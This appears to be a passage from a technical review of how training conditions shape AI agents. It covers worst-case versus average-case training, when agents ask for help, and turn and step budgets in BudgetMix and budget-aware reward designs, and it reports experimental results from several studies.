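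The mix of training episodes matters in practice, even for an agent that knows the rules and could in theory treat each case separately. If a rule is rare, the agent has few chances to learn what to do under it. The kitchen robot that seldom had a teacher, for example, made less use of help even though it could tell when the teacher was there.

An agent that isn't told the rules can sometimes discover them. For example, if nobody replies to its first question, an agent that remembers this can stop asking. But it can't discover a penalty for asking that affects only its reward.

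### Average and worst case

Training for the average allows a bad result under a rare rule in exchange for good results under common ones. Worst-case training selects the policy with the highest minimum reward across the rules. Under worst-case training, an agent in the example that doesn't know the price should never ask, because not asking earns 0.2 whatever the price is. If the low price applies 80 percent of the time, never asking reduces the agent's average reward from 0.44 to 0.2.

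When an agent does know the penalty for asking a question, worst-case training gives it no reason to ask, even if the penalty is low. The agent can earn at most 0.2 under the high penalty, and it earns at least that much under the low penalty whether it asks or not. Its worst result is therefore 0.2 in either case.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, tried several points between the two extremes, although their agents were uncertain about rewards, not interaction rules. In one task, an agent saw a picture of a handwritten digit and could name the digit or ask for help. Naming the digit *a* earned *a* + 1 if it was right and lost (*a* + 2)/9 if it was wrong. A signal showed whether help was available. If it was, asking earned 1/20, more than any wrong answer and less than any right one. If it wasn't, asking lost 11/9. The agent then faced pictures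 of clothes, for which it had never received any reward.

The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards from the digit examples. For a picture of a boot, the networks' predictions could differ on the reward for naming a digit, but were likely to be similar on the reward for asking for help, because that reward had never depended on the picture's content. In each of 100 rounds, the method drew *N* networks, found the *k* that predicted the lowest rewards for the current policy, and changed the policy to raise the rewards those *k* predicted. This is average-case training when *k* = *N*, and it approaches worst-case training when *k* = 1 and *N* is large.

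When help was available, the more cautious policies asked about clothes much more often than the average-case policy did. When it wasn't, they never asked, and they named lower digits, which lose less when wrong. The average-case policy almost never asked then either, so ordinary training with a clear signal was enough to teach the agent not to ask when no help was available. The emphasis on bad cases taught it to ask when it didn't know the answer.

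Caution also reduced accuracy on familiar pictures. With a separate policy for each picture and help available, the most cautious setting (*k* = 1, *N* = 20) asked for help on 10.4 percent of digits and named 84.1 percent correctly, compared with 99.3 percent for the average case. A single policy for all the pictures named 97.5 percent of digits correctly, but it was much less cautious with clothes. In a simpler task where help was always available, it asked for help on 29 percent of the clothing pictures, compared with 89 percent for the separate policies.

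Worst-case training made the picture-naming agent ask more because it was unsure what its own answers would earn but knew the value of help. In the example with two prices, the same kind of training made the agent stop asking. An agent may learn from worst-case training to avoid asking if it is unsure what a question will cost or whether the reply will be any good.

### What a generous allowance teaches

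Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined what happens when the interaction budget is always the same in training and then shrinks. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task:

- FrozenLake, in which the agent finds its way across a grid, with up to 70 turns;
- DeepCoder-MT, in which it submits a program, sees which tests the program passes, and revises it, with up to 10 turns;
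- BFCL, in which it calls software tools, with up to 24 turns;
- InterCode-SQL, in which it writes database queries, with up to 10 turns.

The instructions always stated how many turns the agent had in total and how many were left. The score was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

With the full number of turns, models trained with GRPO scored higher than the original models in all eight comparisons, by 3.8 to 19.5 points. With a quarter as many turns, they scored lower in seven comparisons and the same in the eighth. The largest reversal was in programming, where training raised the 8B model's score from 56.8 to 66.5 percent with ten turns but lowered it from 42.8 to 31.5 percent with a quarter as many. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks can't be solved in so few turns, but that can't explain the results for programs and queries, where every turn is a complete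 submission and the first could be correct.

To find the reason, the researchers placed the original and trained 4B models in identical situations and sampled 16 next actions from each. They could score single actions in two of the tasks. In FrozenLake, they calculated the best result still possible after each move, and in DeepCoder-MT, they counted the tests each program passed. The trained model's actions were better on average than the original's in only 42.8 percent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 percent of DeepCoder-MT situations.

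The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. The researchers made a random wrong move in FrozenLake, or had a smaller model damage the program in the programming tasks. The trained model then chose the better next action in 65.7 percent of FrozenLake cases and 67.3 percent of programming cases. It also finished more of these tasks than the original model, 51.3 percent against 38.6 in FrozenLake and 38.5 against 22.9 in programming. These completion rates are weaker evidence that it is especially good at recovering, because it finishes more tasks anyway when it has enough turns. The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes models make themselves. But in BFCL, where the mistakes came from the models' own attempts, the trained model corrected a failed tool call in 41.4 percent of cases and the original in 27.2 percent.

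This could happen because a program that passes its tests on the tenth submission earns the same reward as one that passes on the first, so training doesn't push the model to get the first submission right as long as it can fix the program later. While the 4B model trained on programming, its reward for finished tasks rose by 0.331, but the average quality of its individual actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues point out that this tradeoff is bad when a mistake can't be undone, as in some financial or database operations.

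They also propose that training mainly helps a model string together actions it was already fairly likely to take. On a set of tasks done by typing commands, the original model assigned the trained model's actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Over whole successful attempts, though, the trained model gave its own text a far higher probability than the original model gave it. The first measurement covers only the actions, while the second also includes the reasoning before them, so part of the contrast may come from a change in how the model reasons.

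### Rewards for single steps

One remedy is to reward good steps directly. This worked on FrozenLake because a program can calculate exactly how good each move is. Models trained on these values kept their advantage under tight budgets. GiGPO also helped on FrozenLake. Like STAGPO, it compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation, and attempts at crossing a small grid often pass through the same squares. But with the 8B model, GiGPO led the original by only 0.6 points at a quarter of the budget.

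The other tasks don't provide such clean information. Two attempts at a programming problem rarely contain the same half-finished program, so GiGPO has few situations to compare. Intermediate steps in tool-calling tasks have no exact score. Under tight budgets in BFCL, GiGPO did about as badly as GRPO. So did PPO, which trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10, but even this strong model's ratings weren't reliable enough across tasks.

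### BudgetMix

Their other remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the ordinary reward and varies the number of turns. For a task with a full budget of *T*max turns, it draws one of ten budgets with equal probability,

*T* = (*k*/10) × *T*max, rounded up, for *k* = 1, 2, …, 10.

Training compares attempts only with others that have the same budget. An attempt that runs out of turns receives no reward. The table shows the scores, in percent, of models trained with GRPO.

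| Task and model | Original, quarter budget | Always full budget in training, quarter budget | BudgetMix, quarter budget | Original, full budget | Always full budget in training, full budget | BudgetMix, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
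| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| BFCL, 4B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| BFCL, 8B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

The researchers repeated the comparison with GiGPO and PPO, bringing the total to 24 comparisons at each budget. At a quarter of the budget, BudgetMix outperformed full-budget training in all 24, by an average of 7.5 points. Its average lead was 5.3 points at half the budget and 4.0 at three quarters. With all the turns available, it still led by 1.3 points on average and fell slightly behind in only two comparisons. Such consistent results are unlikely to come from lucky training runs. The quality of single actions also no longer declined during training.

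What the models learned is less clear. Both kinds of model could read their budget in the instructions, but BudgetMix models also trained with only about 55 percent of the full allowance on average. They may have learned to adjust to the stated budget, or to hurry regardless of it. Stating a false budget in the test would separate these explanations. The study also has no model trained only with a quarter of the turns, so it can't show how close BudgetMix comes to training with the same budget as the test. Because a task counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, the gains may be different for a user who gets one attempt.

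### Writing the budget into every observation

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) examines which reward best teaches an agent to respect a stated budget. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to do everyday jobs in simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a grid world described in text. The budget limited steps, tokens, or calls to the apps in AppWorld, and turns in BabyAI. They trained a separate copy of the model for each kind of limit.

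The agent's instructions state the total budget *B*, and every later observation includes the amount left. If the agent has *b* units left and its next action uses κ units, the following observation shows *b* − κ. If the agent goes over the limit, the observation shows by how much. Testing the agent under a different budget therefore only requires changing a number in the text.

The training reward has to depend on the budget, because telling the model its budget wasn't enough. With a budget of 36 steps, the original 9B model finished only 37 percent of AppWorld tasks within the budget, and the 4B model finished 19 percent. Copies trained only on task success did better, but they used about the same number of steps whatever budget they were given.

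*R* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is the amount it spent divided by its budget, so *c* is above 1 when it overspends. The table lists seven of the ten budget-dependent rewards, with the values each gives to three attempts. The last column shows how far, on average, a method's rate of success within budget falls below that of the best method at the same budget, in percentage points.

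| Name and formula | Success, *c* = 0.8 | Success, *c* = 1.5 | Failure, *c* = 1.5 | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual: *R* − *m* − Λ if *c* > 1, otherwise *R* | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.9 |
| Gate: *R* if *c* ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost: *R* − min(1, *c*/2) | 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate: *R* + 1 − 2σ(2 max(0, *c* − 1)) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
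| Gate-Neg: *R* if *c* ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Trunc: *R*, and the attempt stops at the limit | 1 | n/a | n/a | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag: *R* − *m* | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

Here *m* = ½ min(1, max(0, *c* − 1)), which grows with the size of the overspend, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Λ is a penalty that training adjusts separately for each budget. It rises, up to a maximum of 0.5, when more than 5 percent of attempts at that budget overspend, and falls when fewer do. The table uses Λ = 0.5.

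Linear-Mag probably did badly because it is too lenient. An agent that finishes a task 10 percent over budget still earns 0.95. Gate-Neg is too strict. It generally produced the agents that stayed within budget most often, but they completed fewer tasks, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit.

Dual's two penalties, Λ and *m*, have different effects. Training compares each attempt with others at the same task and budget. If all of them overspend, Λ lowers every reward by the same amount and has no effect on what the agent learns, but *m* still penalizes larger overspends more. If only some overspend, Λ separates them clearly from the rest. The differences between the top four methods are too small to rank them, since most results come from one training run. Gate is the simplest of the four and did about as well as the others.

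The comparison between Gate and Trunc also suggests a possible way to improve BudgetMix. Neither Gate nor Trunc gives credit for a success that comes after the limit, but Gate lets the attempt continue in training, whereas Trunc stops it. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate did better because the agent also learned from what it did after the limit. BudgetMix stops attempts as Trunc does, so letting them continue might improve it, though this would require more computation.

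### New budgets, harder tasks and a new benchmark

The researchers trained the 9B copy for step budgets on six budgets between 10 and 29 steps and tested it on budgets from 4 to 36. Copies trained with the better rewards kept their advantage over the original model and the copy trained on success alone, both at new budgets between the training values and at budgets outside their range. The same was true of budgets for calls to apps. For tokens, the new budgets all lay within the training range, and the BabyAI tests included no new budgets.

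An agent can save steps by putting several calls into one block of code, as the instructions advised. The 9B copies trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. These averages include only attempts that stayed within budget, which at 10 steps favors attempts that happened to combine calls. But the copy trained on success alone, whose attempts were selected the same way, made about one call per step at every budget, so the other copies had learned something about saving steps.

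The advantage also persisted on 417 harder AppWorld tasks, which included unfamiliar apps, and on ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios that the models hadn't trained on. ASTRA's budgets ran from 2 to 14 steps, so most were smaller than any in training. This is good evidence that the habit of saving steps carries over to new tasks. The results don't show whether it also carries over to a new way of interacting, because the researchers gave ASTRA the same code interface as AppWorld and nearly the same instructions.

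Neither this study nor the one by Zhu and colleagues limits how many questions an agent can ask a person. A developer could easily adapt the method by counting each question toward a limit and writing "two questions left" into each observation. The agent would then have to judge whether the person is likely to know the answer and willing to give it, which a step count doesn't capture. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* comes closer to this case because it uses many penalty settings.

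### Making the training harder than the test

Agents sometimes ignore the help available to them. *Reframe* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in models that have a tool for enlarging part of a picture. Such a model may use the tool but then answer from the original picture.

One remedy is to change the rules on purpose during training. After the model successfully uses the tool to enlarge part of a picture, the software removes the original picture with a probability of 0.5. The model then has to work from the question and the enlarged part. In the test, the original picture always stays.

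An attempt without the picture is harder, so comparing it with attempts that kept theirs would make good work look bad. The software therefore decides before each attempt whether to remove the picture, and compares only attempts with the same decision. It has to group attempts by this decision, not by whether the picture was actually removed, because the model keeps its picture if it never calls the tool. A separate reward for enlarging the relevant part of the picture discourages the model from avoiding the tool to keep the picture.

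To measure how much a model uses the tool's result, the researchers supplied the right enlargement, a random one or a blank one. If *G* is the accuracy with the right one and *U* the average accuracy with the two useless ones, the dependence score is

100 × (*G* − *U*)/(100 − *U*),

the share of errors with useless enlargements that the right one corrects. A model trained only on right answers scored 52.6, and one trained with Yuan and colleagues' method scored 69.0. Across seven image benchmarks, access to the tool raised accuracy by 2.0 points for the first model and 3.8 for the second.

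Unlike the film bot and the kitchen robot, this model didn't get worse at working alone. Without the tool, it scored 64.1 percent, slightly more than the 63.9 percent of the model trained only on right answers. It had kept the original picture in about half of its training attempts, and it started with the abilities of a large pretrained model. We can't tell from this comparison how much hiding the picture contributed, because this model also received the extra rewards for using the tool well.

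### What developers must know beforehand

To draw rules at random, developers need a list of what might change. For BudgetMix, they need a full budget for each task and must believe that the real one won't be larger. Lamb and colleagues based their AppWorld budgets on how much a model trained only on success had used, from the attempts that used the least to some that used more. Their models also worked with budgets outside this range, but each was trained with a budget for only one resource, and the study doesn't test whether a model that learned to save steps also saves tokens.

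Agents that read their rules must also receive those rules in the test. Software can count the remaining turns and detect whether a developer has disabled questions. It usually can't determine how many questions a customer will tolerate, so an agent has to infer that from the customer's replies or use the same policy for everyone.

If the agent can't find out which rules apply, its developers must also estimate how common each one will be, because average-reward training favors the rules it draws most often. Worst-case training doesn't need these estimates, but a single unrealistically harsh rule can determine what the agent learns. In the task with digits and clothes, the agent needed a reliable signal that help was available and enough examples to learn what help was worth. When the researchers used only 1 percent of the training pictures in the simpler version, preparing for bad cases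 no longer made the agent cautious.

Reframe depends on the tool still being available in the test, and its training data had to mark which part of each picture mattered. DAgger needs an expert who can label any situation the learner reaches, including those it reaches only when it can't ask questions.

A complete ban on questions is one of the easier changes to prepare for. Developers only have to include enough training episodes without answers for the agent to learn to work alone. If the agent can see that questions are banned, developers don't have to predict how often bans will happen.
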